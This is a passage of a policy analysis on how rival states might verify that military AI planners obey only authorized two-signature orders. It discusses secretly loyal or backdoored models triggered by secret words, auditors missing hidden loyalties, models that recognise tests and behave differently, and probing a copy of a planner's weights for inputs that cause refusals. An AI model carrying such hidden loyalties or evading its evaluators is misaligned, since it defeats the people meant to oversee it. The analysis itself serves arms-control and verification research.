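State B's own auditors have better access than any foreigner and don't have to worry about giving secrets to a rival, but there are limits to how far State A can rely on them. In *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), an American think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that a government's executive branch has every incentive to catch an AI model that secretly favors its developer or a foreign power, but no such incentive to catch one that favors the executive itself.

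Dillingham and colleagues are writing about the United States, where every body now positioned to evaluate the most advanced models is part of the executive branch. That branch also has a great deal of power over the companies that build them. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The executive also controls export licenses for chips and can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues don't think anyone would have to demand a loyal model, because companies learn to anticipate what their regulators want. They also note that officials with enough access to check a model can use the same access to shape it.

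They want Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive's control, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The evaluator would test whether models put the law above any official and would publish its results where possible. Companies might welcome this, because they could tell an official who wanted a hidden loyalty built into a model that the evaluator would find it. But auditors often miss hidden loyalties in experiments, so that reply would be partly a bluff.

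The incentive is less one-sided in a country with real elections. A new president would have good reason to search the system for a loyalty to his predecessor, so anyone who planted one would have to hide it from the system's next owners. A ruler who doesn't expect to be replaced has less to fear from such a search. China's military has its own discipline inspectors, but they work under the Central Military Commission, so if they found a loyalty to its chairman, they would be reporting it to him.

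State A can therefore give some weight to State B's search for loyalties to outsiders, since State B would be protecting itself. A clean audit for loyalty to the ruler deserves less weight if the ruler could have suppressed a bad result. Suppose State A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the planner is secretly loyal to him. An auditor who would find such a loyalty 60 percent of the time, and never raises a false alarm, reports none. If the auditor publishes every result, State A should lower its estimate to about 29 percent. If the ruler could suppress half of all bad results, State A should lower it only to about 41 percent. If he could suppress all of them, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

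An audit that embarrasses its own government is easier to believe. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO review of military AI published in October 2026. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff those principles had filled three of its ten positions.

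A rival could learn from this that American oversight is thin and that Congress's auditor will say so publicly. But it wouldn't learn whom any of these systems obeys, because the GAO asked officials about their projects and didn't test models for hidden loyalties. The kind of evaluator FAI proposes might run such tests, but it would answer to Congress. If it found an override in a nuclear command system, Congress might want the problem fixed quietly and would have little reason to tell Beijing.

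### Three ways to reach insiders

If the ruler keeps both signing keys in his safe, no test of the AI will reveal it, but the aide who opens the safe will know. In the verification scheme by Baker and colleagues, the three layers that depend on people are ways to learn what such an aide knows.

A whistleblower program encourages staff to report violations. Under Baker and colleagues' version, employees could confidentially read some of the claims their employer had made to the verifier and would regularly meet the verifier in person, which would make them harder to silence. The program could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. In State B, inspectors could show officers of the general staff the declaration that their office controls its own key. An officer who was supposed to hold the key but had never seen it would know the declaration was false.

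Interviews can yield information even from insiders who don't intend to reveal any. Inspectors could ask each signing officer separately how he would replace a lost key, when he last refused an order, and who signs when he is on leave. They could compare the answers with one another and with State B's logs. Officers can rehearse a story, but they will find it harder to agree on every detail. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions to protect other secrets. They don't recommend developing more reliable lie detectors, because they could be abused.

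National intelligence agencies can use spies, intercepted messages and hacking without State B's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than its own work. The June memorandum already tells American intelligence agencies to give priority to foreign AI technologies, and to policies governing them, that threaten American security. But State A may not be able to show anyone its evidence without exposing the source, and a source can lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States cited them in making its case for invading Iraq in 2003.

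People in a military command center would risk more by talking than the AI project staff Baker and colleagues had in mind. An engineer who reports a forbidden training run may lose his job, but an officer who tells a rival how his country approves strikes could be executed for treason. State B would also suspect, perhaps correctly, that State A was using the private meetings to recruit spies.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

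The Soviet Union showed how long a large program can stay hidden under a treaty. Around the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, it was expanding a secret program to make them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that used research on vaccines and medicines as cover. At its height, the program employed tens of thousands of people.

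Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program but had no clear idea of its size. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the program. The British and American governments confronted Moscow privately. When their experts visited several sites in January 1991, Soviet officials still denied making weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief and one of the officials responsible for the deception, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had reported. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program the same year.

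Insiders thus revealed violations that the treaty had no inspections to detect. But no senior insider did so until more than 14 years after the treaty came into force, and the visits that followed didn't produce a confession. Many employees also had little to reveal. A technician who thought he was growing bacteria for a vaccine wouldn't have known that he was helping to break a treaty.

### How many people would have to know

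The case for relying on insiders depends partly on how many there are. The chance that at least one reveals a violation is calculated with the same formula as the chance of catching a false log entry by re-running a random sample. Suppose each insider independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing a violation in a given year. With 1,000 insiders, exposure within a year is almost certain (99.996 percent). With five, the chance is about 5 percent, and there is about a 60 percent chance that none of them will have revealed the violation after ten years.

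The 1 percent is an assumption, and the Soviet case suggests that it can be far too high. If only 1,000 people at a time understood what the Soviet program was for, there was one decisive defection in 15,000 person-years over 15 years, or a yearly chance of about 0.007 percent per person. At that rate, 1,000 insiders would have only about a 6 percent chance of exposing a program in any one year. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single event in a police state with closed borders. People in a freer country would probably talk sooner.

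Insiders also probably don't decide independently whether to talk. If the ruler arrests one officer's family, every other officer becomes less likely to talk. The ruler will also choose his accomplices for loyalty, so the five people who know about an override may be those least likely to reveal it.

Building an AI system takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted the credited contributors to some earlier models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But an override is a small addition, and all those people can honestly believe that a system containing one is sound. The headcounts in this table are guesses, and the last column keeps the 1 percent assumption.

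| Secret arrangement | Who would have to know, besides the ruler | Number | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aide's key replaces the general staff's key | The aide and a technician | 2 | 2% |
| The model obeys three secret words | Two or three engineers and the aides who know the words | 5 | 5% |
| The ruler holds both offices' keys | The officials who should be signing, and their staff | 20 | 18% |
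| A second planner runs at a hidden headquarters | Builders, operators and communications staff | 300 | 95% |

Human sources are therefore most useful for detecting the large arrangements, such as a hidden headquarters, which inspectors also have some chance of finding by other means. They are least useful for detecting a replaced key or a password, and the password is also the hardest for inspectors to find in the model. Even the two people in the first row might not both understand what they had done, since the technician may have thought he was replacing an expired key.

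State B could increase the number of people a conspiracy would need. If the rule sat in sealed hardware at every launcher, a ruler who wanted to change it would need crews at every site. State B could also require engineers from different institutions to make each change together, and rotate them often so that more people would eventually see the system. Baker and colleagues note a similar benefit for the technical layers, because somebody has to tamper with a chip or alter its design, and everyone involved could reveal it.

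Baker and colleagues, however, expect personnel-based verification to become less effective as AI takes over the work of AI engineers. A ruler with an obedient coding agent might not need the engineers in the table's second row. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Anyone who removed that training would know about the violation and could report it, but if the ruler removed it himself, there would be no one to interview.

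## How much access and certainty states would accept

Every way of checking State B's declaration requires State B to reveal something, such as its AI's weights, its logs or the names of the officers who sign orders. State A would like to see all of it. State B has to assume that State A would use what it learned if the two ever went to war.

### Why compliance can be dangerous to prove

Arms control agreements would save both sides the cost of an arms race, yet they are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who check one thing also see others. A workable deal must give the monitoring state enough access to detect cheating, but not so much that it finds weaknesses it would choose to exploit. Coe and Vaynman call the tension between these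 requirements the transparency-security trade-off. If the monitoring state needs more access than the other state can safely give, no deal is possible.

Their mathematical model also shows how much depends on speed. Let *s* be the chance that cheating succeeds within a given period, and *t* the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. Success reveals itself, so the chance that the monitoring state finds out is:

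*s* + *t*(1 − *s*)

If cheating is slow and *s* is 5 percent, raising *t* from 20 to 80 percent raises the chance of finding out from 24 to 81 percent. If cheating is fast and *s* is 95 percent, the same increase raises it only from 96 to 99 percent, and the monitoring state nearly always finds out too late. Coe and Vaynman assume that arming is slow, but State B can quickly delete a line from its standing instructions, and more access can't make up for that speed.

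They also find that if openness carried no military risk, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This assumes the monitoring state can respond to cheating as well under the deal as it could without one. State A could not respond as well if it had added a second signature to its own launch procedure because it believed State B's declaration.

Iraq is their clearest case of the trade-off. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs and also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.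 State A could make the same mistake if State B refused to open the office where the ruler's aides work. State B might be hiding an override there, or it might fear that State A wanted to help overthrow its government.

An inspection can also reveal that a state is weaker than others believe. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had learned this, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to protect it. State B might have a planner that wrongly refuses one valid order in ten. Proving that the planner waits for approval could reveal this flaw, and State A might then be less afraid to attack.

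The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections because spies and newspapers could report on battleships under construction. But Harack and colleagues consider outside observation of limited use for learning what a rival's computers are doing, so State A will need State B's cooperation. State B will probably demand equal access in return. In the INF negotiations, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't accept them at its own sites.

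### Forging the conditions for refusal

If State A knew exactly when State B's AI refuses orders, it could create those conditions in a crisis. The check meant to stop a rogue colonel would then also block a lawful order to defend the country. The rules in this table are invented, but State B would need roughly similar ones.

| What State A learns | What it could do in a crisis | How State B could limit the damage |
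|---|---|---|
| The system locks after five rejected orders | Send five crude forgeries | Count only orders from authenticated terminals |
| An approval expires after two hours | Jam the general staff's line for two hours | Provide a second line |
| Both approvals must give the same coordinates | Change one digit on the way | Send each approval by several routes |
| A named deputy signs if the chief is unreachable | Attack the deputy as well | Name several deputies and keep their locations secret |

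Cryptographers usually assume that an enemy knows everything about a system except the secret keys. If State B designed its gate to that standard, it could publish the code and lose little. Jamming and missiles would still work against the gate, but they would probably work even if the code were secret.

Sharing the planner's weights is much more dangerous. With a copy, State A could run the planner on its own computers and try millions of inputs until it found some that caused a refusal. It might discover that an odd phrase in an intelligence report makes the planner treat valid approvals as suspicious, then plant that phrase where State B's analysts would pick it up. State B might not learn of the weakness in time to fix it.

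State B therefore has good reason to let inspectors read the gate's code but keep the planner's weights under its own control. That makes white-box inspection of the planner difficult outside a sealed facility, and gives State B another reason to let the gate make the final decision.

### Technologies with mixed uses

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 weapons technologies and found that two properties matter. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more unrelated secrets an inspector might see. Almost no arms control agreements have emerged for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination Vaynman and Volpe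 call the "dead zone." They expect military AI to end up there.

State B's planner fits that description. State A has an even harder task than telling military AI from civilian AI, because it has to distinguish two military systems that differ only in whose orders they accept. The planner also reads intelligence, supply records and war plans, so anyone who examines it while it is running will learn about all three.

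A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. Vaynman and Volpe found that long-range military rockets became easier to distinguish from civilian ones around 1970, which helped make agreements possible, while space technology became harder to distinguish. Nuclear technology is difficult to classify as peaceful or military, yet states accept intrusive inspections of it. They attribute this to its isolation, since an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's forces.

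State B's gate could be isolated in the same way. It could run on its own hardware in a separate building and only check signatures, so that inspectors never came near the planner. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice for verification. State B would still need to protect the messages passing through the gate, but it could switch to a spare while inspectors examined the gate with test messages.

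Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behavior instead of limiting capabilities for technologies in the dead zone. State A would then watch what State B did with its AI and respond to violations. They acknowledge that the response would come after the damage. State A might accept that for an unauthorized drone flight over its border, but it is unlikely to accept it for a nuclear strike.

### Three inspections or seven

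In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

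*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that both numbers, three inspections and seven, were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. If one of 20 unexplained tremors in a year was a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 15 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 35 percent chance. Experts could have calculated those chances, but their calculations could not have settled which chance was high enough.

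Daley argues more broadly that better monitoring can leave less room for agreement. He considers a deal under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs. Tools good enough to detect a hidden run could also reveal, from the compliance data, a laboratory's schedule or a country's ability to mobilize its computers. The inspected state would have to consider what future AI might extract from data it handed over today, so it would share less. The monitoring state would then have more doubt and ask for more access.

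Even the hourly attestation messages proposed for State B's command center could start this cycle. Each message confirms only that the approved software is running, but after a year State A would know when State B restarts its servers and might notice that restarts increase before major exercises. State B could respond by reporting once a day, which would give a cheater up to 24 hours between reports.

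Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to help arms control by letting states see more from outside. That is plausible for ships and missile silos, because clearer satellite images require no new access. Daley's concern applies more to data that the inspected state has to supply. Better analysis of that data improves detection but also reveals more about the inspected state. If the added exposure outweighs the gain in detection, there is less room for agreement.

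Opponents of an agreement can use any remaining doubt about verification to argue against it. One such doubt in the nuclear test-ban debates was that a country could in theory muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show that opponents stressed the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating this way and the consequences of getting caught.

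A hidden trigger could play the same role in State A's legislature. An opponent could truthfully say that no test can rule out a trigger made of three secret words, and a supporter could truthfully reply that the trigger is useless if a separate gate blocks the order. Coe and Vaynman give such politics less weight than Daley does. They think hawks can block agreements mainly because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous to accept.

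Daley suggests that the two sides test verification methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and a later treaty used the group's ideas, but the work took two decades. State A and State B could begin with a dummy gate that contained no secrets and agree in advance on the attacks it must withstand. A critic who wanted a stricter standard would then have to show which realistic attack the tests had missed.

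### Showing less

Daley wants designers to make monitoring "filterable," meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from other information and the inspected state can confirm what inspectors collected. Sealed facilities, pass-or-fail results and cryptographic proofs are all meant to do this.

A sealed facility, such as the jointly watched data center, would let State A test the planner without taking away a copy. State A would still learn how much hardware the planner needs, how long it takes to answer and how often State B brings a new version. State B might prefer a neutral operator. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off, but both states would have to trust it. The CIA reportedly penetrated even the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. Tests in the facility also can't show that the planner behaves the same way in the command center,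 because it might detect where it is running.

Limiting the output to "pass" or "fail" hides the planner's answers, but State A can still learn a lot if it chooses each question after seeing the last result. Suppose the planner rejects approvals older than some limit between 1 and 1,024 minutes. State A can ask about 512 minutes, then halve the remaining range with each new question. Ten answers are enough to find the limit to the minute, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. State A would then know how long it has to jam the line to make an approval too old for the planner to accept.

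State B could insist on fixing all the questions beforehand and reporting one result for the whole set. If that result were a "fail", State A could not tell whether the planner had obeyed a forged strike order or misread a date. State B could also limit the test to clear cases, such as approvals that expired a week ago, which reveal little about the planner's exact limits. But a careful cheater might put an override near those limits, where inspectors had agreed not to test.

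A zero-knowledge proof could show that a committed model produced a particular result without revealing the model or its input. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. State B might use such a proof to show that every order in its log had two valid signatures.

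Even this proof would reveal something if State A knew how many entries it covered, since a jump from 30 to 300 orders in a week could mean that State B was preparing for war. State B could add dummy entries to keep the number constant. The proof, like re-running the log, couldn't reveal a trigger, missing entries or one person using both keys.

Mathematical proof is more promising for the gate. Dong notes that it can sometimes check whether code behaves as claimed. For a short program, it might show that no input leads to a release without two valid signatures, which testing cannot establish. State A would still have to confirm that the gate runs that program and that orders cannot bypass it.

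Daley cites research that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he says nobody has shown that a whole system would withstand a hostile state. He also points out that a zero-knowledge proof can't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

### Adding up imperfect evidence

Since no single method is conclusive, State A would have to combine several. Suppose it starts with even odds that State B is cheating and then gets three clean results. The probabilities in the second and third columns are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a system like State B's.

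| Result | Probability if State B complies | Probability if State B cheats | Ratio | State A's confidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find no violation | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 52% |
| Insiders report nothing | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.63 | 64% |
| Hardware records match | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 72% |

The ratio shows how much more likely a clean result is from a compliant state than from a cheating one. If the three sources are independent, State A can multiply the ratios:

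0.99/0.90 × 0.98/0.60 × 0.99/0.70 ≈ 2.54

The odds of compliance rise from even to about 2.54 to 1, a probability of 72 percent. The clean tests add little because most cheaters would pass them too.

The sources may not be independent, because State B's security service might prepare the test site, choose the officers for interview and guard the hardware. In the worst case, whatever keeps the insiders silent also defeats the tests and the hardware records. A cheating State B would then get three clean results 60 percent of the time, rather than the 38 percent expected if the sources were independent (0.90 × 0.60 × 0.70). State A's confidence would be only about 62 percent, the same as from the insiders alone.

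One source can also catch cheating that another misses. A ruler who tells very few people may not have enough helpers to falsify the hardware records, while one who recruits more helpers runs a greater risk that somebody talks. In the best case, the three sources catch entirely different cheaters, 10, 40 and 30 percent of them, or 80 percent in all. State A's confidence after three clean results would then be about 83 percent. The same three results can therefore justify anything from 62 to 83 percent confidence, depending on how far the sources miss the same cheaters. State A should spend some of its effort finding out who controls each source.

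Failed tests also need careful interpretation. In this example, a cheater is ten times as likely as a compliant state to fail a test, so a single failure would lower State A's confidence that State B is complying from 50 to about 9 percent. But a compliant State B would have about a 4 percent chance of at least one bad result in each round, and about a one in three chance over ten annual rounds. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make deals harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even though it complied. The two states would need an agreed way to investigate a failure before either acted on it.

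A refusal to grant access is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, because an honest state may also refuse. Suppose State B would refuse to open its ruler's offices 90 percent of the time if it were cheating, and 70 percent of the time if it were honest but nervous. If State A initially considered the two equally likely, a refusal should lower its confidence that State B is honest from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

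### How sure State A would have to be

What State A should do at 72 percent depends on the stakes. Suppose it is deciding whether to require a second signature on its own strikes only because State B does. Let *p* be the probability that State B complies, *b* the gain to State A if both states show restraint, and *c* its loss if it shows restraint and State B cheats. The expected gain from restraint is:

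*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is positive when:

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

If the loss from being cheated is four times the gain from mutual restraint, the threshold is 80 percent, so State A's 72 percent isn't enough. It would be enough if the loss were only twice the gain, because the threshold would then be 67 percent. If the loss were 99 times the gain, which is conceivable when the danger is a nuclear first strike, State A would need 99 percent.

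State A could try to reach 80 percent confidence by adding another independent test, such as an inspection of the gate's wiring. The test would need to be one that a compliant state would almost always pass and a cheating state would pass no more than about 62 percent of the time.

State A could also accept less certainty if it limited the harm that State B's cheating would do to it. It might require two signatures only for a first strike and let one officer order a defense against incoming missiles. It might also keep the ability to return to a single signature within an hour. But State B's inspectors would notice how quickly State A could drop its own check, and they would have less reason to trust State A.

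### A state that wants the check anyway

The threshold applies to restraint that State A wants only if its rival shows it too. A government may want two signatures to protect itself from its own generals, whatever the rival does. If that protection is worth *d*, restraint pays when:

*p* > (*c* − *d*)/(*b* + *c*)

If *c* is still four times *b* and *d* is twice *b*, the threshold falls from 80 to 40 percent. If *d* is at least as large as *c*, State A should adopt the check even if it is certain that State B is cheating.

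The same reasoning should make State A somewhat more willing to believe State B, because State B also has to worry about its generals. If this raised State A's starting estimate from 50 to 70 percent, the three clean results would raise it to about 86 percent, enough to pass the original threshold.

A ruler's self-interest is good evidence that some check on unauthorized orders exists, but much weaker evidence that the check applies to his own orders. Self-interest also gives him a reason to keep inspectors out, because a foreign power that wanted to organize a coup would study the system that protects him from one, as Saddam Hussein feared. Lonergan notes that China considers AI's risks to the security of the regime and the Party as well as to international security, so Beijing may value such a check and still refuse to let Americans inspect it.

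### Those who expect China to cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI agreements because it intends to break them. They say American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members didn't obey it. They consider meaningful verification "almost impossible" against such an adversary, since the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change. They say an AI model wrote most of the section that makes this point. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and move as fast as possible.

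Their strongest evidence is about enforcement. After the First World War, other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but did too little about it. According to a 2026 occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, where Dodge works, Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If State B expects State A to ignore violations, even excellent monitoring will not deter State B from committing them.

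Dodge and Hochberg's argument about China's motives applies less well to an authorization check. They have in mind rules that would slow American AI development while China caught up, but requiring a second signature on strike orders wouldn't slow anyone's research. The legal difference between the two countries is also smaller here than they suggest, because American law lets the president order a nuclear strike alone, and the executive can rewrite many of its own rules on military AI.

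Someone who already suspects State B of cheating would draw a different conclusion from the same evidence. If they started from a 10 percent chance that State B complies, the three clean results would raise their estimate only to 22 percent. Reaching 80 percent would take results 36 times as likely from a compliant state as from a cheating one. No realistic inspection is likely to provide that soon, so for people this suspicious, the case for a check has to rest on its domestic benefits.

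### Those who want proof instead of trust

Dong agrees that promises aren't enough. She argues that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other, and that China and the United States should build tools that make trust less necessary. These would include repeatable tests by third parties and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. She concedes that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognize a test, so verification would have to be continuous.

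Dong also argues that American safety standards protect American companies as well as the public, and that Beijing can't separate an evaluation based on those companies' closed models from the companies' interests. State A should take this complaint seriously, because State B could object on similar grounds if State A wrote all the tests for State B's planner. Dong wants the two sides to design the tests together, which could make the results easier for both to accept but would also tell State B more about what to expect.

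American proponents make a similar case. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the United States speed up work on verification technology so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. It also recommends measures to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. The Center for American Progress says that agreement requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

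These proposals mostly concern civilian AI, where the two countries can share more because they have fewer secrets to protect. Neither Dong nor the American proponents suggest inspecting a command system. Their work could still help State A, because a military agreement would need much the same equipment to prove which model is running, and engineers could find the equipment's faults in civilian use first.

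### Building confidence without verification

Lonergan argues for confidence-building measures, such as the planned US-China dialogue and incident channel, which don't depend on verification. She says they could reduce the risk of accidental escalation while leaving both countries free to develop AI.

The threshold formula helps explain their appeal. Suppose State B warns State A that its planner will take part in an exercise on Tuesday. If the warning is true, State A avoids a needless alarm, and if it is false, State A loses little as long as it keeps its forces at their usual readiness. Because *c* is so small, State A can use the warning even if it is far from certain that State B is telling the truth. But if State A relaxes on Tuesday because of the warning, State B could use the exercise as cover for an attack, and *c* becomes large again.

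The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the United States and China can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adapting existing military channels, including a defense telephone link, to cover AI.

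China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a Brookings discussion in which Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favored technical exchanges, including on how to test systems that may recognize a test. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thought standards and guidelines were more realistic than arms control. He rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate.

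State A and State B could do something similar without revealing anything dangerous. They could exchange blank copies of their authorization rules, agree on what counts as an approval, and promise to explain any order released by mistake. Each could demonstrate its gate with dummy keys. None of this would show State A what State B does in secret, but it could prevent some misunderstandings. If they later agreed to inspections, it would also give inspectors a written rule to check against.

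*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022) finds that agreements can succeed without formal verification and can be valuable even if some states violate them. It argues that fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime more than international disapproval does. Fear of reprisal works for a ban on poison gas because soldiers know when the enemy has used it. State A would not know if State B's ruler skipped the second signature, so fear of reprisal would do little to make him wait for it.

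Confidence-building measures can also backfire. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* recounts a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team tried to reassure the Chinese team by moving an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. The Chinese team instead concluded that the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit. State B could cause similar alarm by announcing that it had moved its signing keys into bunkers. It might only want both offices to keep control of its missiles during an attack, but State A could easily conclude that State B was preparing for war.
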